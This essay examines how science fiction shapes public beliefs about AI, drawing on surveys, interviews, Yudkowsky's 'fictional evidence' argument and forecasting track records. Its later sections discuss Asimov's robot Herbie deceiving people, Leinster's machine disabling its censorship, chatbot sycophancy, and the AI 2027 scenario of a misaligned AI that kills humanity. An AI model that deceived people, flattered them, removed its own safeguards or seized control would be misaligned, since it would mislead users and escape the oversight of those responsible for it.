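For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 to describe AI in one word. Robots were again the most common answer, with about 37% saying something like "robot" or "android". Another 20% named an existing technology, and 11% named a future one, often a character such as R2-D2. In Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots*, a quarter of British respondents thought AI meant robots, while 42% gave a plausible definition. In *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, a paper on how IT professionals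 and other people think about AI, Polish respondents most often gave a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or a self-driving car as an example.

In Brewer and colleagues' survey, science fiction viewing didn't predict whether people gave a general answer about technology, the category in which robots were the most common answer. People may have picked up the image of robots somewhere else, perhaps from toys, factories or stock photographs in newspapers. Or films may have spread it so widely that people now have it whether or not they watch science fiction.

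### What people think AI can do

Nader and colleagues asked people which abilities on a list AI could have. About half said it could replace human jobs, and 44% said it could carry out surveillance. Only 19% thought it could take over the world, and 7% thought it could feel emotion. Asked about the future of AI, 49% were optimistic and 20% were pessimistic. These results suggest that films have not convinced most Americans that a robot uprising is coming.

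The British respondents were gloomier. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal described eight possible consequences of AI to them, matching the four hopes and four fears in their scheme. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, did not. The difference from the American results may be due as much to the questions as to the countries. Someone asked whether she is optimistic about AI can think of whatever she likes. The British respondents were given specific scenarios, so their answers show how they felt about those scenarios but not how often they thought about them.

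People are worse at recognising the AI they already use. Among Nader and colleagues' respondents, 77% correctly identified digital assistants as AI, and the same share identified self-driving cars, which most of them had never used. Only 47% identified the systems that recommend films and products. Although 60% said they understood what counted as AI, 35% thought wireless networks were AI.

*What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* describes a survey with an even larger gap, in which 90% of people knew that voice assistants used AI, but only about a third associated AI with online shopping, video streaming or social media. The paper distinguishes "visible" AI, which people encounter as a device, from "invisible" AI, which works in the background. In another survey that Nader and colleagues cite, 63% of Americans knew that robots used AI, but only 38% knew that computer vision did,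 although many robots need computer vision to navigate.

This pattern resembles what films depict. HAL and Samantha talk, and no famous film has a recommendation system as its villain. But real voice assistants also talk, and the companies that sell them usually advertise them as AI, so people could learn to recognise them as AI without having seen *2001*. To show that films cause the gap, researchers would have to find it larger among people who learn about AI mainly from films.

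Some people also believe that machines already do things they can't. Nader and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of respondents thought autonomous robotic surgery was already happening in the United States, when a surgeon had to be present and involved. Films may contribute to this belief, but so may the term "robotic surgery".

### Whether films make a takeover seem possible

Nader and colleagues tried to link people's beliefs to where they got their information. About 560 respondents named entertainment as a source of information about AI, almost as many as the 572 who named the news. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world.

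People who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were more likely to think AI could replace jobs and carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news. Respondents could tick several sources and several abilities, and some people tick more boxes than others. Anyone who ticked many sources would probably tick many abilities too, which could produce these links even if neither the news nor entertainment had any influence.

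The differences were larger when Nader and colleagues compared people who thought that entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who thought it didn't:

| Belief | Share among those who found portrayals realistic | Share among those who found them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
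| AI could carry out surveillance | 45% | 59% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the first row leaves out people with no definite view. People who trusted fiction were more open to romance with a machine and less likely to say that AI could take jobs or spy on people, risks that news reports discuss more often than films do. Among people with a definite view, 83% of those who trusted fiction were optimistic about AI, compared with 64% of those who found the portrayals unrealistic.

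Nader and colleagues report the difference in takeover expectations as statistically significant (p = 0.005). A chi-square test on the four published counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if there were no link. The published value may come from a fuller table that includes undecided answers. The four counts alone are weak evidence of a link between trusting films and expecting a robot takeover.

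The stronger link with romance could also reflect reverse causation. Someone who already believes she could love a machine will find *Her* more realistic than someone who finds the idea absurd.

People find some works of science fiction more realistic than others. A majority judged *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, while only 35% said this of the *Terminator* films and 29% of *The Matrix*. Nader and colleagues suggest that audiences disregard the stories they consider far-fetched and learn from the others. If so, *Her* may have influenced beliefs more than *The Terminator*, despite being much less famous.

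### Why disaster is easier to picture

People use *The Terminator* to picture the future even when they know it is unrealistic. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none were studying science or engineering. They were each asked to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was, and separately to say what they actually expected to happen.

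The students easily imagined bad futures. One student described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students at some point used a film title as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!", and assumed the interviewer would understand.

Students described good futures in much less detail. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, and very few mentioned a positive example from fiction. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", and they argue that science fiction gives people detailed plots for disaster but almost none for success.

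Only two of the students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought that it exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films unreasonably negative.

The interviews are good evidence that these students found disaster easier to describe than a good future. They are weaker evidence that science fiction is the reason because, as one student pointed out, contentment gives people less to describe. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions about a technology with few famous films, such as new building materials. If people described good futures in just as little detail, films about AI couldn't be the main explanation.

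### Asking people whether films influenced them

Researchers could also ask people whether films have influenced them, but people evidently don't reliably know where their ideas come from. Only eight of the 60 Budapest students said that they noticed no influence from science fiction, and seven of those eight had brought up science fiction themselves during the interview. This fits the finding that readers remember claims from stories better than they remember the source.

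But mentioning a film isn't proof of influence either. A student who says "Like the Matrix!" may only be using a convenient example of an idea she worked out herself. And the students who said that films had influenced them may have been making a reasonable guess. Most people have heard that films shape our fears, so it's an easy explanation to give an interviewer.

Even an accurate memory of a film may not show how it affected someone's beliefs. In the focus groups for *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, one participant thought they had probably first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, and said the films had made AI seem like a fantasy world. For that viewer, *The Terminator* may have made AI seem less real rather than more frightening.

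### After ChatGPT

Both American surveys of attitudes to AI date from 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of their respondents had never had a long conversation with a machine. If availability explains the influence of films, that influence should weaken once people have examples of their own. The two rounds of interviews in Budapest are a rough test of this.

The students interviewed in 2021–22 knew AI mainly from films and assistants such as Siri, which several didn't consider real AI. Those interviewed in 2024–25 had often used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied more on that experience when they talked about the future. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that machines wouldn't be truly creative in the foreseeable future. In the second, hardly anyone did, and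 some feared AI was already taking over artists' work.

Some students felt that using AI showed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk this well. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed a different group of 30 students in each round, so some of the change may be due to who took part. An experiment could separate the influence of films from that of using AI by randomly assigning people to watch a film about AI, use a current AI system for a week, do both or do neither, and then asking them all what they expect AI to do.

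## Why is it a mistake to reason from a story as if it were evidence?

If an experiment found that watching *The Terminator* makes people expect machines to revolt, they might still be right to expect it. Psychologists can test whether a film changes people's minds, but whether the film gives them a good reason to change their minds depends on what counts as evidence.

The best-known argument against treating stories as evidence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He set it out in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk. Fictional evidence means invented events or characters that people use as if they were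 observations of the real world.

Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people responded first by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew these stories were made up, and most of the essay is about how a story can mislead people even when they know that.

### Writers choose what makes a good story

Even the most careful science fiction writers need a plot that holds an audience, which a forecast doesn't have to do. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of this from *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on how humanity might end. The paper describes "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories and neglect those that don't. Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place.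 He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

The AI disaster in Bostrom's own paper would also make a poor film. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine has no grievance, and nobody gets a chance to fight it. Bostrom put this fourth in a rough ranking of the ways humanity could suddenly die out, ahead of engineered viruses and asteroids.

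His remedy was to raise one's probability estimates for boring scenarios and lower them for exciting ones, though a boring disaster may still be unlikely. He didn't measure the bias, and he considered the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, so it is hard to say how large the adjustment should be.

The way writers choose their plots also limits how much anyone can learn from stories. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagines a box for testing lottery numbers that always beeps for the winning combination but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. A beep is four times as likely for the winner as for a loser, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Yudkowsky explains in *Bayes' rule* (2016) that one updates a belief by multiplying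 its prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

The same rule applies to films. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of someone making a famous film about a robot revolt is 0.90 in a world where a revolt is likely and 0.85 in a world where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.85, or about 1.06. A viewer who thought there was a 10% chance that she lived in the first kind of world started with odds of 1 to 9. The film moves them to 1.06 to 9, a probability of about 10.5%. A beep from the lottery box would have raised the same belief from 10% to about 31%.

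The two probabilities are probably close together. *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* both appeared before there were electronic computers to observe. Audiences evidently like stories about rebellion, and writers would have supplied them whatever real machines turned out to be like.

Even dozens of these films add up to little evidence, because they aren't independent. If they were, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, 39 of them would take the viewer from 10% to just over 50%. But once *The Terminator* had made money, studios would have produced sequels and imitations in either kind of world, so each new one adds almost nothing. In a discussion of *Strong Evidence is Common*, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, said that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of information and ignore the correlations between them.

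Nobody can say whether science fiction's successful predictions are more than luck without also counting its failures. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay mentioned successes such as Jules Verne's fairly accurate travel time to the Moon, Arthur C. Clarke's geostationary satellites and John Brunner's computer worms, but pointed out that people forget failures such as the space pirates who navigate by slide rule. Clarke's satellites aren't even a clear success for fiction, since he proposed them in a technical article.

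Fiction is an especially poor guide to what a machine much more intelligent than us could do. In a 2012 lecture Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who did much to popularise the idea of the singularity, said that "it's hard to write stories" set after it. If the most powerful characters are superhumanly intelligent, ordinary humans can't understand much of what is going on. A writer can spend a week on a plan that the machine supposedly makes in a second, but it still has to be a plan that the writer can think of and the audience can follow. In most films the plan also has to fail. Skynet in The Terminator, for example, starts with the American nuclear arsenal and loses the war to the survivors.

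Vinge also said that science fiction writers who want to seem realistic get into trouble if they leave the singularity out, because many of their readers think it is very likely. So a singularity in a novel may mainly be evidence of what readers already believe.

### One path, with every detail filled in

A novelist has to choose one outcome, even where a forecaster would assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of a story told as a forecast, in which Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft. His weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. The remaining 5% covers "too many minor outcomes to list here". A novelist has to give Bob one weapon and can't tell her readers that she doesn't know which. Mark Twain came close to admitting such uncertainty in "A Medieval Romance", which breaks off when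 he says that he can't see how to get his hero out of trouble.

One reader agreed that stories aren't analysis but doubted that the lack of probabilities was the reason. He had once tried to write a story using the rules of a role-playing game, to make it more surprising, not more realistic. Yudkowsky answered that chance can help produce a story, but the finished story still doesn't describe the probabilities. Someone analysing the stock market has to be able to say that it has a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling. It isn't enough to roll a ten-sided die and announce that the market will fall.

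Another reader teased Yudkowsky that his own blog posts rarely use probability distributions either. The joke exposes a weakness in this part of the argument, because a statement can be evidence without giving probabilities. If a witness says "I saw him leave at nine," that is evidence because she would have been less likely to say it if he had stayed. The lack of probabilities shows that a story isn't a forecast, but a story fails as evidence because the writer would probably have chosen the same events whether or not they were going to happen.

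A story's short name can make the many details its writer chose sound like a single possibility. *The Matrix* requires machines to become highly intelligent, fight a war against humanity, win it, keep the survivors alive, need them for power, store them in pods, and pacify them with a simulation set at the end of the twentieth century.

Suppose a plot has ten details, and each is 70% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first five all happen is about 17%, and the chance that all ten happen is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). For *The Matrix*, 70% is generous, because its machines use people as a power source, and people take in more energy as food than anyone could get back from their bodies.

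Extra detail can make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the probability of the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures. The invasion made a better story by giving the break a cause, but the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both do.

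This calculation only counts against the complete plot. Someone who says "like *The Matrix*" may just mean that people could lose control of intelligent machines. That claim requires far fewer details, so it can be much more likely, and showing that the pods make no sense doesn't refute it.

### Letting a film choose the question

In another essay, *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a murder with almost no clues in a town of a million people. A detective suggests that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. Snodgrass could have done it, but so could almost anyone else in town, and the detective has no reason to discuss him rather than his neighbours. Singling him out is already a mistake, even if the police then examine the case against him fairly.

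Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they begin a conversation about AI by asking whether machines will put us in capsules. He calls this jumping to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. A bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so each bit doubles the odds. The beep from the lottery box is worth two bits. A 100-bit proposition is so specific that its odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. The table shows how evidence changes those odds.

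| Bits of evidence | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | About 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 103 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 107 | 128 to 1 | 99% |

After 98 bits of evidence, the claim has a one in five chance of being true, and nine more bits make it almost certain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to pick the claim out from its rivals, and anyone who starts by asking "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has picked one out without that evidence.

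In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a theory that was based on evidence. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that passes only one wrong theory in a million would still leave about a hundred wrong ones. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein couldn't have found the equations of general relativity without already having a great deal of evidence for them. That would explain why he was so sure of the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919.

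A reader of the Einstein essay objected that Einstein might have been lucky, since most theorists think they are right and turn out to be wrong. A screenwriter could be lucky too, and one of the existing films may prove roughly accurate, but nobody could tell in advance which one without evidence from outside the films.

The figure of 100 bits is also an illustration, since nobody has counted the possible futures. The real number would depend on how specific the claim is. The full plot of *The Matrix* might well need 100 bits or more, while the claim that machines will take control from people needs far fewer. Yudkowsky takes that claim very seriously, and he wanted people to discuss it without starting from a film.

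A film can also restrict a discussion among people who don't believe it. If they start from *The Matrix*, they picture robot armies and ask who would win, although a far more intelligent machine might not need an army. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if there were no other options. People who accept such a question may never ask how many kinds of mind people could build, or how much depends on how they build the first ones. Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of relying on other people's imaginations was that people stopped using their own.

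### Remembering a film as if it had happened

In the second *Terminator* film, Skynet launches its nuclear attack on 29 August 1997. Yudkowsky noted that people who had seen the films didn't spend that day in fallout shelters, but he thought some of them still treated the story as something that had really happened somewhere else. When he asked them to suppose that someone built a very intelligent AI, they would reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, they sounded as if they were citing the fall of an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century. They used the film as a precedent because it came easily to mind.

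Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a story as evidence. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Tunç Blumenthal is the most technologically advanced of a group of time travellers, but he doesn't seem especially powerful. Someone in a discussion cited him as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

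He could reasonably have said that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's own view of the future. Vinge's choice really happened, unlike Tunç's injuries, so it can be weak evidence of what a well-informed writer thought.

Viewers who see several similar characters can form a category from them, much as someone who has seen three zebras knows roughly what to expect from a fourth. In *Star Trek*, the Borg are a species of cyborgs, part flesh and part machine, who absorb everyone they conquer into a collective mind. Yudkowsky wrote that when somebody mentions brain-computer interfaces, people who have watched the Borg expect the users to be cold, dress in black and walk with heavy steps. These viewers have no real Borg to generalize from, yet they wonder whether the future will contain Borg and don't ask how anyone would know that connecting a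 brain to a computer makes a person less kind.

Realistic details don't make a story evidence, because the author still decides what happens. A reader discussing one of Yudkowsky's later stories gave the example of a character who prays and then wins the lottery. People do pray and do win lotteries, but the author chose to make one follow the other. Similarly, missiles and computer networks exist, but screenwriters decided what Skynet would do with them.

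Yudkowsky relied partly on the psychology of the time. He wrote that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, and asked how much damage a two-hour film might do. This part of the essay is weaker now, because psychologists have since failed to reproduce several famous experiments of this kind. Nader and colleagues also found no link between getting information about AI from entertainment and thinking that it could take over the world. Yudkowsky's only evidence for how people talk about AI was his own conversations with them. He could be wrong about how often people treat stories as evidence and still be right that doing so is a mistake.

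### Is it really a fallacy?

A fallacy is usually an argument whose premises don't support its conclusion, such as "Skynet attacked humanity, so a real AI would too." This example fits LessWrong's definition of generalising from fictional evidence, which is drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. The mistake resembles judging a country by an unrepresentative sample of its people, with the added problem that the sample is invented.

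The people who annoyed Yudkowsky mostly weren't making an argument. They were asking questions like "You mean like *The Terminator*?", which can't be invalid the way an argument can. He partly acknowledged this when he wrote that people can go wrong without believing anything false. He also deliberately left a slip in the essay. Near the beginning he says that some people defend their "use of the example", and later he points out that *The Matrix* isn't an example of anything.

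How to correct the mistake depends on its cause. If someone counts Skynet as a real case of an AI turning on its makers, reminding them that it is fictional should be enough. If they already know that but discuss only the possibilities they have seen in films, they need to hear others. If films are the first thing that comes to mind, a reminder may help somewhat, as it did when heavy television viewers estimated how common crime was, but real examples would probably help more.

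In the Budapest interviews, many students used film titles as shorthand, but hardly any considered science fiction highly realistic. This suggests that few people are making an error of logic. The problem looks more like one of framing, and memory may explain why the same few films keep coming up. "Fallacy" is a fair word for offering a plot as a reason to believe something, but too strong for merely mentioning a film.

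Some critics thought futurists were going much further than that. The blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who complained that hard-core futurists had started to dismiss all science fiction as an "irrational" way to think about the future. The post's author took him to mean Yudkowsky, among others. Yet in the comments on his own essay, Yudkowsky had defended reading science fiction as a way to learn how varied the future could be.

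### Comforting stories are no better

The argument applies to friendly machines too. Studios would make films about lovable robots whether or not real AI was going to be safe, because audiences enjoy them and the films sell toys. Someone who trusts future AI systems because of Data or the Minds of the *Culture* novels has no better evidence than someone who fears them because of Skynet. Asimov's stories don't show that his Laws would keep anyone safe, and because he needed the Laws to go wrong to have a plot, the stories don't show that such laws are bound to fail either.

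Frightening films can be falsely reassuring too. In *2001*, HAL kills most of the crew, but the last astronaut disconnects it by hand. Most plots need an enemy that people can recognise and fight, and usually one that they can beat. Anyone who concludes from such scenes that we could always unplug a dangerous machine is relying on fictional evidence. Bostrom thought that correcting for good-story bias would shift probability towards disasters that make poor stories, and might raise our estimate of the total risk of a catastrophe for humanity. If he is right, films could make people worry too much about robot armies and too little about AI as a whole.

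Dismissing a warning because it resembles a film gives the film too much weight in the other direction. In the first illustration, the film raised the viewer's confidence that a revolt was likely from 10% to 10.5%. If she later decides that the film shouldn't have influenced her, she should return to 10%. She would need some other reason to go lower.

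## When can a story tell us something true about AI?

The case against fictional evidence applies to treating a plot as an observation. Four other uses of stories are easier to defend. A story can test a principle, as a philosopher's thought experiment does. It can raise a possibility that nobody had considered, or convey what its author really expects to happen. It can also make an abstract danger concrete enough to plan for.

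Philosophers disagree about how much people learn from fiction. Gregory Currie (1996), in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, asked how we can learn from falsehoods, since most fiction is false and its readers generally know it. His later book, *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), argues for modest claims about what fiction teaches, partly because people are too optimistic about how well authors understand psychology. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's (2020) review of the book, also titled *Imagining and Knowing*, quotes its complaint about a double standard. People who say that fiction teaches us about life are rarely asked for evidence, while those who say that it spreads ignorance or bad behaviour are, as Currie thinks they should be. By this reasoning, anyone who wants evidence that *The Terminator* misleads viewers should also want evidence that *Her* prepared them for chatbots.

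In *Learning from Fiction?*, the literary scholar Brian Boyd replies that Currie misunderstands science. In Boyd's account, Currie trusts science and philosophy because experiments, arguments and other experts test their claims, while nothing comparable tests a novel. Boyd answers that science also depends on imagination, and that its boldest ideas often overturn ones that seemed secure and may be overturned themselves. This explains well where ideas come from, but it gives no reason to believe an idea before testing it, and a novel about AI usually leaves the testing to its readers.

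### A robot that tells people what they want to hear

A thought experiment uses an imagined case to test a general rule. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether you should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. If you shouldn't, justice can't simply mean giving back what you owe. The friend doesn't have to be real, because a single possible exception refutes a rule that is supposed to always hold. The philosopher Noël Carroll has argued that literature can work the same way.

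Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) shows how the First Law, the rule that a robot must not harm people, could lead a robot to lie. A manufacturing fault has given a robot called Herbie the power to read minds. Herbie falsely tells Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, that the colleague she secretly loves also loves her. It also falsely tells a mathematician that his boss has resigned and chosen him as successor. Herbie lies because it can see how much the truth would hurt them, and the First Law covers emotional harm as well as physical harm.

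The humans then ask Herbie what went wrong at the factory. The Second Law requires it to answer, but the First Law takes priority. Calvin points out that getting the solution from a machine would hurt the men's pride, and that not getting it would hurt them too. The First Law therefore forbids both answering and staying silent. She repeats the dilemma until Herbie breaks down.

The story shows that a machine could follow a rule against harm and still deceive everyone around it. This follows from the rule itself, so it holds even if nobody ever builds a robot that reads minds. Herbie's breakdown, however, is Asimov's invention, because nothing in the Laws implies that a machine facing an impossible choice would go mad.

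An author can also rig a thought experiment by leaving an assumption unstated. Herbie counts the pain a person would feel now but not the worse pain of finding out later. A more far-sighted robot might have told Calvin the truth at once. So the story refutes the First Law only if we combine the Law with a short-sighted idea of harm. Asimov could fairly reply that the Law doesn't mention time, and that an engineer would have to decide how far ahead the robot should look. Philosophers usually keep their imaginary cases short, which makes assumptions like this much easier to notice than in a two-hour film.

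Chatbots also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with their own views. Asimov described a similar failure but attributed it to the First Law, which chatbots were not given, so rewriting that law would not address the cause of sycophancy in chatbots.

### A possibility that was missing from the list

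In 1946 Murray Leinster published "A Logic Named Joe", a story in which every home has a networked machine called a logic that answers questions. One of them, Joe, has a small fault that makes it unusually keen to be useful. It switches off the network's censorship, and soon any logic will explain how to murder your wife without getting caught. Joe has no grievance against humanity, and the narrator jokes about the ambitious robots in other stories.

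A reader of Leinster's story in 1946 could have come away with a good question about what such a network should refuse to tell people. Developers of language models now have to answer that question, for instance when someone asks for help with a biological weapon. But the reader would have had no good reason to think the problem was likely to arise. The story stands out now because of what has happened since, and the same magazines were full of other machines that were never built.

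A story can suggest a possibility for planners to consider, but they need other evidence to judge how likely it is. Good-story bias also skews which possibilities stories suggest, so planners have to look elsewhere for the duller disasters.

It is also easy to dismiss a story's claims too quickly. Gavin Leech, who helped score old predictions by science fiction writers, says he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name.

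### How often science fiction writers were right

An author who is seriously trying to predict the future deserves about as much trust as their record supports. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned Leech's consultancy, Arb Research, to check the records of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech worked on the project, which Karnofsky describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky chose the writers by searching online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, a phrase he vaguely remembered, so that he wouldn't be picking people he already knew had guessed well.

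Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, then searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Its scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no existing trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

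The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out 69 ambiguous results. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, about technology and dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
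| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected land vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one source that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it.

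Karnofsky concludes that their record was "fine". He had a stake in the answer, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to respond to people who dismiss all long-range forecasts. It is hard to say whether a hit rate of 44% is good, because that depends on how surprising the claims were, and the difficulty ratings rely on the scorers' guesses about what was obvious decades ago. Asimov's five out of six is too small a sample to prove much, since it is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

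Scores also vary widely depending on who judges the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked a list of predictions that an article had cited in support of this figure and found that 7% had come true. Karnofsky mentions another assessment, which found that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false. His predictions for 2019 did much worse.

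Luu assessed several people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that all had poor prediction records. The better forecasters he looked at had deep knowledge of their subject and tended to learn from their mistakes. He chose those forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. Still, it gives readers some reason to consider a novelist's knowledge of computers before the vividness of her novel.

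These figures measure how well the writers predicted the future in essays and interviews, because Arb scored no fiction. A plot may not be a forecast even when a good forecaster wrote it. Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* reports that Asimov denied having a gift for prophecy. His example was his story "Everest", in which no climber ever conquers the mountain. It came out after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

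### The machines that films expected

Nobody seems to have scored films about AI the way Arb scored essays. But several familiar films and series share expectations about what intelligent machines would be like, and we can compare those expectations with the systems of 2026.

One expectation was that AI would be strictly logical. In "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, the crew defeat an android by telling it that everything a certain man says is a lie, after which the man says that he is lying. The android can't resolve the paradox and shuts down. A language model can explain the same paradox, joke about it and carry on. It learned from enormous amounts of human writing rather than from a set of axioms. HAL boasts that no computer of its kind has ever made an error, but language models do make errors, and these are often more like a student's bluffing than a failure of logic. For example,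 a model will sometimes invent a source and cite it with complete confidence.

Fiction was also often wrong about language. Data can pilot a starship, but he struggles with jokes and contractions such as "can't". Real machines became fluent before they became dependable at many other things. HAL and Samantha are exceptions, since both hold natural conversations, and someone who judged fiction only by those two would have thought it fairly accurate about language.

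The third expectation was that AI would have a humanlike body. Much of the most valuable AI work in 2026 is software engineering, which doesn't need one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gathers estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of about four times, while a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's own central estimate is two times. Lifland and colleagues also judge that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is yet secure against current AI agents, which can threaten a company's computers without a body.

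They cite early results in which, on tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments. Yet Brendan Halstead, one of the three, thinks the bottleneck to fully automated programming could be sound reasoning and alignment. Film computers usually reason perfectly but lack human warmth, whereas warmth is easy for real systems in 2026 and people worry more about whether their reasoning is sound.

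These examples don't fairly measure how often fiction is right about AI, because a different choice of films would give a different result. To measure this fairly, researchers would need to sample films without looking at whether their predictions came true, list what each film implies about machines, and decide in advance what counts as a correct prediction.

### A story written to be checked

Some forecasters now write their forecasts as stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes in detail how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming and then its research, while China steals one of its models. By the end of 2027 the company has AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. The AI is misaligned, and a committee that has seen the warning signs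 has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives with a good deal of luck.

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had tried this before. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but also lists misses. The chip controls came in 2022 rather than 2024, for example, and the expected wave of AI propaganda didn't arrive. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

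When Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo how a scenario differs from speculative fiction, he said that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would really happen. That aim doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. But unlike novelists, he and his coauthors also published numerical forecasts alongside the story, wrote two endings, and have said which parts they believe. Coauthor Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that they tried to make the main points the most likely ones, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AI a particular goal, and he recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

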